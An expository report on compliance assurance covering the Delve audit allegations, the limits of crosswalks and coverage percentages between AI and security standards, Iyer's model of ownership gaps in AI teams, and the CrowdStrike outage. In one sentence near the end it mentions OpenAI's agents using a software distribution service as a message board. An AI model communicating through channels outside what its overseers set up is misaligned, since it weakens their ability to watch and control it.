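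The department has committed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the comptroller's office has since made a related criticism of the city's own use of AI, saying that the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they used. A spokesman replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. This could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI, and a list compiled from their own reports is not enough to tell which.

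### The allegations against Delve

The audits described above all involved some examination. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American company whose software automates preparation for security certificates, of selling certificates without any. According to the summary in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 reports and for ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, and sent customers to audit firms that approved the results without proper testing.

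In *Delve*, the accuser, DeepDelver, relied on a leaked spreadsheet and reports. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures that its customers had never put in place. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes the spreadsheet as public and linking to hundreds of confidential draft reports. An analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports allegedly showed that someone had written the auditors' conclusions and test results in advance. Customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package, far less than established audit firms charge.

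Drafts are weaker evidence than signed reports. Companies that use the same software may have similar controls, and a template with standard wording is not fraudulent in itself. A company that only prepares evidence could argue that the opinion belongs to the independent auditor who signs it. The accusation therefore depends heavily on what the auditors did before signing. The drafts prove little if the auditors tested the controls and corrected the text, but signing the drafts as received would mean that no audit took place.

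DeepDelver, Delve's accuser, writes that the company dodged customers' hard questions by insisting on calls, during which its founders mentioned famous clients. Delve and Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, have since parted ways. On 21 May 2026, Chio (2026) still referred to the claims as allegations in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio, who runs a company called Coverbase, argues that the affair reveals a gap between what a SOC 2 report describes and what is happening inside a supplier.

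If every allegation is true, the audit firms would have failed to do a job that was clearly theirs, so this would not be an unowned gap. They had the duty to test, the authority to refuse a clean opinion and the means to ask for evidence. The case matters because a customer could hardly have noticed the failure. A SOC 2 report describes the tests, and a false description can look exactly like a true one. IANS warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable.

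### The case for checklists

Even a weak checklist can help, because the alternative is often no requirement at all, and an organisation with no list may neglect basic work that everybody knows how to do. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied organisations that must follow security standards in fields such as electricity, health care and finance. The standards set a minimum, and organisations add their own measures where they see gaps, as New York City's cybersecurity agency did with its tax records. The minimum matters most in organisations that have no team to find such gaps.

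A checklist also makes omissions visible. Before the Netherlands Court of Audit developed its framework in 2021, the Dutch government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms. With the framework, the auditors could establish that two of the nine bodies had done no privacy assessment. That finding is much harder to dispute than a general impression that the police were careless with data.

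Specific requirements are also easier to enforce. Card companies can fine a business between $5,000 and $100,000 a month until it complies, and NERC can fine a power company up to $1 million a day. Legislators can also reward compliance. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they have implemented appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's cybersecurity framework. A law that instead protected businesses with a good security culture would be hard for companies to plan for and for courts to apply.

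Penalties and rewards have side effects, however. The grid expert consulted by Stevens and colleagues said that NERC fines companies even for violations they report themselves, which discourages them from looking for problems beyond the required checks. In the version of the payment-card standard that the researchers read, companies with certain optional controls, such as automated monitoring, faced additional checks, so a company could improve its score by removing those controls. Ohio's law will reward real protection only if courts ask for evidence that the controls worked.

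Checklists are easiest to defend for duties that have no named owner. Asking who owns a system takes a minute, and a reviewer who had asked Equifax who owned its disputes portal might have found the missing designations before the breach. The question helps much less when the named owner cannot do the work.

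## How far a mapping between standards shows coverage

When an organisation follows several standards, its compliance staff rarely work through each one from the beginning. They do the work for one, then use a crosswalk to find out how much of the next they have already done. If the furniture retailer had built a management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and a business customer then asked about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a crosswalk could save the retailer weeks of reading. The retailer might also use the crosswalk to calculate its *coverage*, the share of a standard's requirements that its controls satisfy, and tell the customer that it was 90%. That figure depends on what each row of the crosswalk means and how the retailer counted the rows.

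### What one row can mean

Many crosswalks just mark a pair of clauses with a tick or list them side by side. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) explain in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, NIST's guide to making such tables, that a row of this kind indicates only that two items are related. The reader can't tell whether the items are equivalent, whether one is part of the other or must come before it, or whether they merely overlap.

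The guide offers several more exact mapping styles. In one, the mapper picks one of five relations from set theory for each pair of items. The last column of the table below adds what each relation implies for a company that fully meets item A.

| Relation of A to B | Definition | What meeting A establishes about B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | The company meets B |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | The company meets B |
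| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | The company meets part of B |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has content the other lacks | The company meets some part of B, of unknown size |
| No relationship | A and B do not overlap | Nothing |

A tick can stand for any of the first four relations. The company has nothing left to do for B if the relation is equal or superset, but it still has work to do, possibly most of it, if the relation is subset or intersects. Subset and superset also swap when someone reads the table from B to A, so a tick that means full coverage in one direction may mean only partial coverage in the other.

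The mapper also has to state whether the comparison is based on the wording of the two items, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out. NIST's cybersecurity framework has a sentence about managing the identities and credentials of authorised "users", and its privacy framework has almost the same sentence about "individuals". The two sentences only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people. NIST maps them as equal in meaning.

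Another style in the guide records how one item helps to achieve another. The first item may be an example of how to achieve the second, an integral part of it, or something that has to come before it. The retailer, for example, has to list all its AI systems before it can review each of them. If the mapping linked these two items with a plain tick, the retailer would get credit for the reviews when it had only made the list.

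### Following ticks from one table to the next

Joining two mappings makes the problem worse. Suppose a standard's clause on human review has ten elements, and the retailer's clerk review of refunds meets six. The retailer has named a reviewer, trained her, given her the evidence and allowed her to reject a refund, and it records each decision and the reason. It falls short on the other four because the clerk can't switch off the refund tool, has no stand-in when she is ill and has no deadline for acting, and nobody tests the review.

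A second standard's requirement about stopping a faulty system has ten elements. Five of them are also in the first clause: a record of each decision, the power to switch the system off, a stand-in, a deadline and a regular test. The retailer meets only the first of these five. But one table has a tick linking the clerk review to the clause, and another has a tick linking the clause to the requirement. Compliance software that joins the tables will put a tick beside the duty to stop a faulty system because the retailer keeps records.

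The control meets six of the clause's ten elements, and the requirement shares five of those ten. The control must therefore meet at least one of the shared elements (6 + 5 − 10 = 1) and can meet at most five. The table has the same tick whether the number is one or five. The retailer may also meet some of the requirement's other elements through unrelated work, but the mapping is no evidence of that.

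Adding a third table removes even that guarantee. If the requirement shares five of its ten elements with one in yet another standard, the control may meet none of those five, but the software will still show a tick. Chains of equal or superset relations hold as long as the basis of comparison stays the same, but chains of overlaps do not. Scarfone and colleagues warn mappers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. They also rule out automatically converting "intersects with" into one of the supportive relations, because that label does not record the nature of the overlap.

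### How the count sets the percentage

Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 — SP 800-53 Coverage* rates how well SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, addresses each of 37 items in the AI standard. It rates none as full (85–100%), 11 as substantial (65–84%), 18 as partial (40–64%) and 8 as weak (1–39%). Open Security Architecture estimated these ratings itself and advises readers to have qualified assessors validate them. The total also depends on what counts as covered, since 11 items have at least substantial coverage but 29 have at least partial coverage.

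| What counts as covered | Items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Any match at all | 37 of 37 | 100% |
| Partial or better | 29 of 37 | 78% |
| Average of all the ratings | – | 53% |
| Substantial or better | 11 of 37 | 30% |
| Full only | 0 of 37 | 0% |

A company could publish any of these percentages without misstating any rating. Counting any match is the least informative method. On the same website, Open Security Architecture's *CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4 — SP 800-53 Coverage* compares SP 800-53 with an older standard for cloud security. It rates coverage as full for 71 items, substantial for 108 and partial for 18, with an average of 77.8%. SP 800-53 fits the cloud standard better than the AI standard, but counting any match gives 100% for both.

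Counting only full matches understates coverage because it excludes areas such as logging, where the website reports just a minor gap and SP 800-53 has a whole family of controls. The average is a compromise, but it gives logging the same weight as the labelling of training data, which the catalogue barely covers. A company whose main risk was badly labelled data would learn very little from the 53% figure.

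*AspisAI* (2026), which describes software for monitoring compliance with several standards, reports mapping coverage of 88.5%. It counts a requirement as covered if it appears in at least one group of related requirements, and 23 of the 26 selected requirements do. This is a sensible measure of how much the standards have in common, but a manager who saw only the percentage could easily mistake it for the share of requirements the company meets.

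Mappings also differ in the total number of items they count. Open Security Architecture's 37 items all come from the AI standard's annex of controls, and the website leaves out one control on data preparation. It does not rate the standard's numbered clauses, which cover topics such as leadership, internal audit and management review. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a commercial product, counts 80 controls in the same standard.

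Coverage also depends on which standard the mapping starts from. The Art of Service calculates that work on the older cloud standard provides evidence for 69 of the 93 controls (74.2%) in ISO/IEC 27002, an international list of security controls. In the other direction, work on the ISO controls provides evidence for 111 of the 197 cloud controls (56.3%). Both figures could be right, because the two standards differ in length and detail. But the seller counts 24 gaps in the ISO controls on that page, and on another page about the same pair it counts only 3 ISO controls without a direct equivalent. The pages may use different definitions or come from different dates. A customer who saw only one page would have no reason to suspect that the other gives a different count.

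### Rows that pair unlike duties

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider of a crosswalk between the AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk is a table that compares the framework with the final draft of the ISO standard. It places at least one ISO item beside each of the framework's 72 outcomes but does not state how any two items are related. Someone who only counted matches would therefore conclude that the ISO standard covers the whole framework.

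Some rows are quite convincing. One pairs the outcome on training staff in risk management with the ISO clause on competence, and another pairs the outcome on documenting roles with the ISO items on roles, responsibilities and authorities.

The row for decommissioning is much weaker. The outcome Govern 1.7 in NIST's framework requires procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, but the crosswalk matches it only to a control on "AI system operation and monitoring". The retailer could monitor its assistant carefully for years and still have no plan for the stored conversations, staff accounts and access tokens when it switches the assistant off. The abandoned test account behind McDonald's hiring chatbot is an example of what can be left over.

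The row for Manage 2.4, the outcome on deactivating a system and assigning responsibility for doing so, is no better. Its four ISO counterparts concern the system's intended use, information for users, technical documentation and processes for responsible design. A company could satisfy all four without giving anyone the authority to switch the system off. The row omits the ISO items on roles and authorities, which would be a natural match for this outcome.

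A missing pair doesn't prove that the standard has a gap, either. Manage 4.3, the outcome on communicating incidents, has three counterparts, but the ISO control named "Communication of incidents" is not one of them. The crosswalk pairs that control with Measure 2.1, which is about documenting test sets and metrics. An analyst who trusted the crosswalk would look for incident reporting in the wrong place.

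Some labels are also inconsistent. Item B.2.2 is "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another, while B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" in two rows and "Management review inputs" in a third. Either the number or the name must be wrong in the rows that differ, so the reader can't tell which requirement the mapper meant. NIST's staff review each submission before listing it, but the stated test is whether it accurately reflects NIST's own framework, and the page gives no such test for the other document.

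### A product mapped to the wrong requirements

Companies that sell compliance tools often publish crosswalks between their products and the main standards. For example, Data443's *Mapping AI Controls to NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001* covers the company's product Vaikora, software that checks what AI agents do and can block their actions. The paper's table rates Vaikora's coverage of each requirement as "Full", "Partial" or "Reference". All four items below are rated "Full", although Data443's names for them differ from those in the NIST crosswalk.

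| Item | Data443's name | Name or subject in the NIST crosswalk | Evidence Data443 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 8.3 | Information security for AI | AI risk treatment (main clause); external reporting (annex) | Architecture diagram and login settings |
| ISO 8.4 | Resources for AI systems | AI system impact assessment (main clause); communication of incidents (annex) | Export of budget settings |
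| NIST Measure 2.8 | Privacy | Transparency and accountability | Log entries without message content |
| NIST Measure 2.11 | Incident response readiness | Fairness and bias | Replayed timeline of an incident |

The two ISO rows give two names each because the standard uses each number for both a main clause and an annex control. Data443 presents its items as annex controls, but its names match neither the clauses nor the controls.

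The mistakes would matter to a company that relied on the table. If the retailer's assistant refused refunds more often to customers with foreign names, the evaluation needed to detect this would fall under Measure 2.11 of NIST's framework. The retailer would see that measure marked "Full", with a tamper-evident log as the evidence, even though nobody had compared the refusals. A spending cap, which Data443 offers for 8.4, does not assess a system's impact or communicate an incident to anyone.

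Data443 defines a "Full" rating to mean that Vaikora is the "primary control owner". But a control owner has to answer for the control when it fails, which software can't do. The company states that its crosswalk is not a certification and does not replace an audit, but it also suggests that compliance staff put the spreadsheet in their evidence packages, where a later reader may see the rating without the disclaimer.

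Like Data443, Open Security Architecture gets some control names wrong. It describes A.10.2, the control most relevant to duties that nobody holds, as concerning third-party AI components, but the crosswalk on NIST's website calls it "Allocating responsibilities". It describes A.9.4 as a restriction on the system's autonomy, but the crosswalk calls it "Intended use of the AI system". Some of the ratings behind its 53% average therefore seem to compare SP 800-53 with requirements that the ISO standard does not contain under those numbers.

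These errors may arise partly because ISO charges for its standards, so people who write crosswalks sometimes work from summaries. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which maps its own controls to seventeen frameworks, marks its ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers as unverified for this reason and tells readers to check them against their own copy of the standard. More people who write crosswalks should do the same. These tables are too few to show how common such errors are.

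### What researchers have measured

The best evidence about coverage claims comes from products that detect attacks on computers. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use. Sellers of security products label their detection rules with techniques from the catalogue, and many advertise how much of it they cover. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of three major products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as they stood in October 2022.

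The products covered between 48% and 55% of the 191 techniques if one labelled rule was enough to count a technique as covered. Sellers also grade their own rules by risk, and a low grade means that an alert probably deserves little attention from analysts. When Virkud and colleagues counted only the rules that Splunk and Elastic graded high risk or above, coverage fell from 52% to 25% for Splunk and from 48% to 26% for Elastic.

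The researchers then found 37 named threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two of the products had rules for. The labels agreed completely for only one of the 37, and for 19 of them no two products shared a technique label. In one case, Splunk and Elastic had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a common network command. Elastic labelled this use as a sign of an attacker controlling the machine, and Splunk labelled it as a sign of an attacker stealing data.

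One piece of malware can do many things, so two products may label it differently because they have rules for different parts of its behaviour. Virkud and colleagues consider many of these conflicting labels equally valid, and a MITRE employee suggested to them that the diversity could be a good thing. That may be true for an analyst who wants an explanation of an alert, but it doesn't help a buyer comparing two percentages, because the same technique label can stand for protection against different threats.

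Full coverage would not be a sensible goal. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, and the researchers found good reasons for most of these omissions. For example, software on a company's computers can't observe an attacker reading about the company on social media. But a firm that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

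These labels link detection rules to a catalogue of attacks, so the percentages do not apply to crosswalks between AI standards. Direct measurements of crosswalks are much scarcer. *AppSec Core* (2026), a model of the tasks involved in building secure software, tested whether paired items in its hand-made mappings had the same main security objective. They did in 42.8% of pairs, compared with 8.7% of randomly shuffled pairs. At least one objective, main or secondary, matched in 70.3% of pairs, compared with 21.2% of shuffled ones.

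The hand-made mappings are far better than chance, but the check only measures whether two items have broadly the same purpose, and two items can share a purpose without one satisfying the other. No independent expert has reviewed the model, and nobody has measured whether two people would produce the same mappings. Links based on similarity agreed much less well with an outside reference than the hand-made mappings did, which is a reason for caution for companies that plan to generate crosswalks automatically.

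*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) measures agreement between people on a related task. Two raters scored the strength of 15 controls in each of two projects on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60.0% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. These figures are rough because there were only 30 cases, but they suggest that careful raters often differ by a level.

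Shifting ratings by one level can change a coverage total a lot. If another rater placed all 37 of Open Security Architecture's items one level lower, the number rated substantial or better would fall from 11 to 0, and if they placed them all one level higher, it would rise to 29. Real disagreements would go in both directions and partly cancel out, so the uncertainty is smaller than that range. Still, a single set of judgements isn't precise enough to justify a website publishing an average to one decimal place.

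Choices made before the mapping begins also affect the result. *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations* (2025) maps a European law on product security to MITRE's recommended defences. To keep the analysis simple, it lets each defence match only one legal requirement, with doubtful cases settled by negotiation between its authors. A defence that serves two requirements therefore appears beside only one of them, and the other can look less well supported than it is.

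The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *The CSA CCM Mapping Scope* explains that the centre mapped a cloud security standard to ATT&CK but deliberately left out the controls on policies and procedures, because it was interested in technical capabilities. That was reasonable for its purpose. But a reader who did not know this and took every unmapped control for a gap in coverage would conclude that almost all organisational controls were useless against attackers.

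### ISO standards and the EU AI Act

Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), researchers at the European Commission, found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that the international standards then under consideration "partially cover" the EU AI Act's requirements for trustworthy AI, and that new European standards were already planned for many of the remaining gaps. The analysis is relevant to the many companies that hope an ISO certificate will take them most of the way to complying with the Act, but it appeared before both the Act's final text and the publication of ISO/IEC 42001, so it is only a rough guide to the position now.

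The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 "are not aligned" with the quality management system the EU AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a separate standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that the European committee also declined to work with the international bodies on two other key standards, one on risk management and one on trustworthiness.

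The standards differ mainly in whose risks they address. BABL AI's *EU Advances Harmonized Standards for AI Act Implementation*, summarising a brief by the Commission's researchers, says that many international AI standards focus on an organisation's goals or performance, while standards for the Act must address risks to people's health, safety and rights. The two overlap, since ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on assessing a system's impact on individuals. But if the retailer used AI to screen job applicants and accepted the risk of unfair rejections because few applicants would sue, it might have followed its own risk process and still failed to address the risk the Act covers. A crosswalk row pairing "risk assessment" with "risk management" would not show this.

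If the Commission accepts a European standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, an annex will map the Act's legal requirements to the standard's clauses. Authorities must then presume that a system following the standard meets those requirements, unless they can show otherwise. An error in that annex could therefore have legal consequences, which is a good reason for the Commission to review the substance of each standard before accepting it, as it intends to do.

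### Gap levels and owners in the AI Controls Matrix

The current version of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 247 controls in 18 areas of security (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). For each control, the mappers decided whether another framework covers it completely ("no gap"), in part ("partial gap") or not at all ("full gap").

| Other framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
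|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST's AI framework and its generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

All the percentages are shares of the Matrix's own 247 controls, so the second row shows how much of the Matrix the ISO standard covers. Bregkou cites the 59% as support for using the Matrix to prepare for ISO certification. The Matrix may well be useful for that, but the 59% doesn't show how much of the ISO standard the Matrix covers.

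AIUC-1's measured coverage depends heavily on which controls are included in the total. Bregkou reports that 97 of its 104 full gaps are in matters such as physical security, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. Excluding those 97 controls raises the share with no gap from 28% to 47%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one applies to a company that holds AIUC-1 certification and none of the companion standards.

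The contrast between ISO/IEC 42001 at 59% and NIST's framework at 7% is harder to explain. Bregkou attributes the NIST result to NIST having written a risk framework, not a catalogue of controls. But the ISO standard is also mostly about management, and Microsoft's crosswalk found an ISO counterpart for every outcome in NIST's framework. The mappers may have been more willing to accept a general ISO clause as covering a specific control. Checking this would require reading the individual rows.

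Those rows can be more helpful than the totals. *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025) notes that the first version of the ISO mapping points to controls in other ISO standards that may close a partial gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's mapping for its older cloud standard has columns for a first and second review and for the extra control a company would need. The alliance also warns there that the document may contain inaccuracies and outdated information.

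The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) also has a column for ownership. It divides responsibility among five kinds of organisation: the model provider, the provider of a platform that connects models to a business, the application provider, the cloud provider and the customer. Each can download guidance for its role. According to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, some controls belong to one party and others are shared.

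The Matrix's ownership column improves on a crosswalk that names no owners, because two companies can use it to see which of them should act. But each owner it lists is a type of company. The furniture retailer, which holds two of these roles, would be assigned many controls and would still have to choose the person responsible for each. The column also can't show whether that person gets the necessary information or has the authority and means to act on it.

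### Crosswalks as navigation aids

Much of this criticism would be unfair to people who meant their tables only to show readers where to look. Scarfone and colleagues recommend plain crosswalks for pointing readers to more information, particularly when a mapper has few resources. They also advise against recording every weak connection, because a table with too many rows loses its value. Users of a crosswalk still have to read both documents to understand how two items are related. NIST cautions that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document "comprehensively covers" the other.

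A crosswalk is useful for navigation. Comparing each of NIST's 72 outcomes with each of the 38 controls in the ISO standard's annex would mean checking 2,736 pairs, not counting the standard's main clauses. Even a flawed crosswalk narrows this to a few candidates for each outcome. An engineer who looks up decommissioning and finds only "operation and monitoring" can read that control, see that it doesn't cover decommissioning, note a possible gap and write a separate procedure.

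The defence fails when the table goes to someone who will not read the documents. MITRE warns users not to treat ATT&CK as a checklist, but Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used it to judge how well their products worked. A procurement officer who receives a spreadsheet of ticks from a supplier seldom has the time to check each row, or a paid copy of the ISO standard to check it against. Suppliers know this, so whoever presents the table as evidence should be responsible for stating the type of relation, the missing elements and the method of counting.

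Even a perfectly accurate crosswalk can leave a duty without an owner. Stevens and colleagues found that the US tax standard requires a review of access policies but doesn't name a reviewer. If a second standard has the same omission, the correct relation between the two requirements is "equal", and a company can copy the omission from one to the other and still get a full score. The crosswalk would also miss the conflict between the retailer's two refund limits. The €50 policy would match a clause on policies and the €100 tool would match a control on system limits, but no row would cover the duty to compare the two figures, because neither standard lists it.

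## Does dividing assurance cause the gaps?

It is tempting to conclude that nobody compares the furniture retailer's two refund limits because the retailer divides its assurance between a certification auditor and a red team. But a company can divide the work and still give somebody the comparison, and a company with a single assurance team can forget it. The claim that division causes unowned gaps therefore needs an argument, which has three premises:

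1. Some harms can be stopped only if a technical signal leads to an organisational decision.
2. When a company divides its assurance, each group checks its own layer.
3. Nobody has the task of connecting the two.

If all three hold, harms of this kind will get through even when both groups do their work well.

The first premise is true. For example, OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach stopped nothing until somebody decided what they meant. Automatic limits make such cases less common but don't eliminate them. A refund tool with a fixed limit needs no decision when a customer claims €80, but somebody still has to set the limit and change it when the policy changes.

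The second premise describes a practice that is common but not necessary. The Netherlands Court of Audit used one framework for both governance and IT controls, which helped it discover that the identity office could not check its own passport-photo algorithm.

The third premise is the weakest because it does not follow from the second. Doctors prescribe medicines and pharmacists dispense them, but pharmacists must also check prescriptions for errors before filling them, so someone is responsible for the handover even though the work is divided.

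Salahuddin and colleagues suggest why the third premise might often hold for AI in public bodies. IT, cybersecurity, legal and procurement departments each have a formal mandate, but none of these mandates covers front-line employees' use of AI tools. The researchers call this a "governance vacuum" and attribute it to mandates that predate the widespread use of AI. An employee can adopt a new tool in minutes, while a new rule takes months or years. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how common the vacuum is. If they are right, the vacuum exists because nobody updated the division of work, and a single department with an equally old mandate would miss the same tools.

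### What Iyer's model derives

The most formal version of the argument is Iyer's model of how well a team's arrangements cope with AI failures. It describes each team by five components and gives the team three scores for each failure scenario.

| Component | What it contains | Score it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership map | The role that answers for each part of the system | Escalation |
| Verification mechanisms | Tests and other checks | None |
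| Escalation triggers | Conditions that should raise an alarm | Detection |
| Authority map | What each role may do to contain a problem, such as undoing a change | Containment |
| Monitoring surface | The events the team can observe | Detection |

Detection, containment and escalation are each scored from 0 to 2. Detection gets 2 if an alarm responds directly to the failure, 1 if the team sees only indirect signs or learns of the failure afterwards, and 0 if there is no alarm. Containment gets 2 if a role can stop the harm directly, 1 if it can do so only partly or by hand, and 0 if no role can. Escalation gets 2 if there is a clear owner, 1 if several teams can work out who should act, and 0 if there is no owner. The total ranges from 0 to 6, and Iyer treats 2 or less as low.

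In Iyer's worked example, one team's AI model supplies figures to another team's software, and the first team updates the model without announcing it. The average output stays the same, but the outputs spread more widely around it. Suppose the figures are fraud scores for refund claims, which used to fall between 0.4 and 0.6 and now fall between 0.2 and 0.8. If the receiving software rejects every claim above 0.7, it will start rejecting some claims it would have accepted before the update.

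Detection scores 0 because every figure is still within the range the first team promised, and the second team's software receives only valid numbers. Containment scores 1 because the first team can restore the old model once somebody has traced the problem to the new one. Escalation scores 0 because the first team sees nothing wrong and the second does not own the model. The total is 1 out of 6. If the receiving software is designed to allow for variation, detection and escalation each rise to 1 and the total becomes 3.

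Iyer then compares three types of team: ordinary software teams, hybrid teams that add AI to ordinary software, and "AI-native" teams, whose agents plan and carry out actions without approval for each step.

| Team type | Scenarios counted | Low (0–2) | Medium (3–4) | High (5–6) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AI-native | 15 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

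The number of scenarios differs between teams because Iyer leaves out failures that a team cannot have, such as an agent's mistake in a team without agents. This is reasonable, but it determines the result. When Iyer counts every scenario for every team, ordinary software teams have the most low scores.

The worked example does not seem to be among the five low scores, because Iyer reports that no team in this comparison scored 1 or less. The scenarios about boundaries between teams were apparently counted separately. Elsewhere Iyer gives 15 low scores for a fully AI-native team, ten more than the five here. Iyer does not explain the difference, but the ten boundary scenarios for the two kinds of unprepared receiving software would account for it if they all scored low.

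All of these figures come from Iyer's descriptions of the three team types, not from observation. By definition, the AI-native team has no owner for the behaviour of its outside tools, its agents' chains of actions or its boundary with other teams. Four of the five low scores include a 0 for escalation. Giving the team an owner for each of these three areas, and changing nothing else, removes all five low scores.

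Iyer also varied the definitions at random 2,000 times. As long as the three owners stayed missing, AI-native teams still had the most low scores in about 89% of trials. The result is therefore fairly robust to Iyer's other choices, but it can't be evidence that real teams lack those owners, because Iyer assumed they do.

Iyer questioned a panel of three senior engineering managers to check the assumptions against practice. They recognised the items put to them in 90 of 94 ratings, and two said they wanted receiving software that could handle variation but did "not see it happening". The panel's answers make the scenarios more credible, but the panel is much too small to establish how teams usually assign ownership.

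More basically, the model cannot test whether dividing assurance causes the gaps, because it never varies how a company divides its assurance. Verification, the component closest to assurance, affects none of the three scores. The model does support the narrower claim that failures go uncovered when owners are missing, whatever the reason.

### CrowdStrike's two numbers

The CrowdStrike outage may be an example of a large failure inside one company with clear ownership, which would show that disasters of this size can happen without a gap that nobody owns. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its Falcon software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Falcon works partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations.

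CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule, introduced in February 2024, that was defined with 21 input fields when Falcon's code supplied only 20. Tests did not reveal the mismatch because every test rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that checked for a particular value in that field. The program that checked rules before release relied on the definition file, which listed 21 fields, so it passed the rule, and Falcon then tried to read a value that did not exist.

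The mismatch closely resembles the retailer's two refund limits, but both of CrowdStrike's numbers were in software, so dividing technical from organisational assurance can't have caused it. The missing comparison was also simple, since CrowdStrike wrote an automatic check on the day of the outage and had it in use eight days later.

It is not clear who was supposed to keep the two numbers aligned. CrowdStrike's analysis lists six findings and a fix for each, but the findings don't identify a responsible role. The transcript of a congressional hearing, *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), records the committee's chairman, Mark Green, asking who had decided to launch the update and whether AI had done so. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers replied that AI had not, and that the update was part of a standard process that released 10 to 12 updates a day. He did not name anyone.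 Meyers led the company's threat-intelligence business, so he may not have known. A developer may have been responsible for matching the numbers and missed the error, or nobody may have been responsible.

CrowdStrike's decision to send the update to every customer at once looks more like a risk the company accepted than a duty nobody had been assigned. The company released new program code in stages, which limits the damage from a mistake, but Meyers told the committee that content updates such as this one "had not previously been treated as code". The risk was foreseeable. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the security company Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and then begun to release updates gradually. CrowdStrike's executives presumably had the authority and means to do the same.

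The outage is therefore not a usable contrast case with clear ownership, but it shows that two parts of one company's software can be inconsistent for months without anyone comparing them.

### Cost, complexity and team structure

Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026) reports that shareholders blamed the outage on haste, alleging that executives put "speed over everything else". At the hearing, another congressman quoted an article claiming that some CrowdStrike staff had two months for work that would normally take a year. These are allegations, and a judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026. But pressure to work quickly is a serious rival explanation for many incidents, including OpenAI's, where executives reportedly put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring.

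Pressure and missing ownership should leave different records. If pressure was the main cause, the person responsible for a check will usually have asked for time or money and been refused, or have skipped the check to meet a deadline. If nobody owned the check, there will be no such request. The two can also reinforce each other, because a company short of time can most easily drop work that nobody owns.

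The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more pessimistic explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity, where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and tight coupling, where trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. On this view, appointing an owner for every join would fail because nobody could list all the joins in advance.

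Perrow's theory only partly fits the CrowdStrike outage. Sending an update to millions of computers at once is extreme tight coupling, which releasing it in stages would loosen. But the fault was not an interaction that was hard to foresee. The software expected 21 input values and received 20, a mismatch that could be found by comparing the two numbers. OpenAI's agents, which used a software distribution service as a message board, are a better example of behaviour that would have been hard to list beforehand.

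A third explanation is that the gaps come from divisions among the people who build a system. In *How do committees invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that an organisation tends to design systems that copy its own lines of communication, an idea now known as Conway's law. Two teams that rarely talk will tend to build components that fit together badly. If this explains unowned gaps, merging the groups that check the builders' work would not remove the cause.

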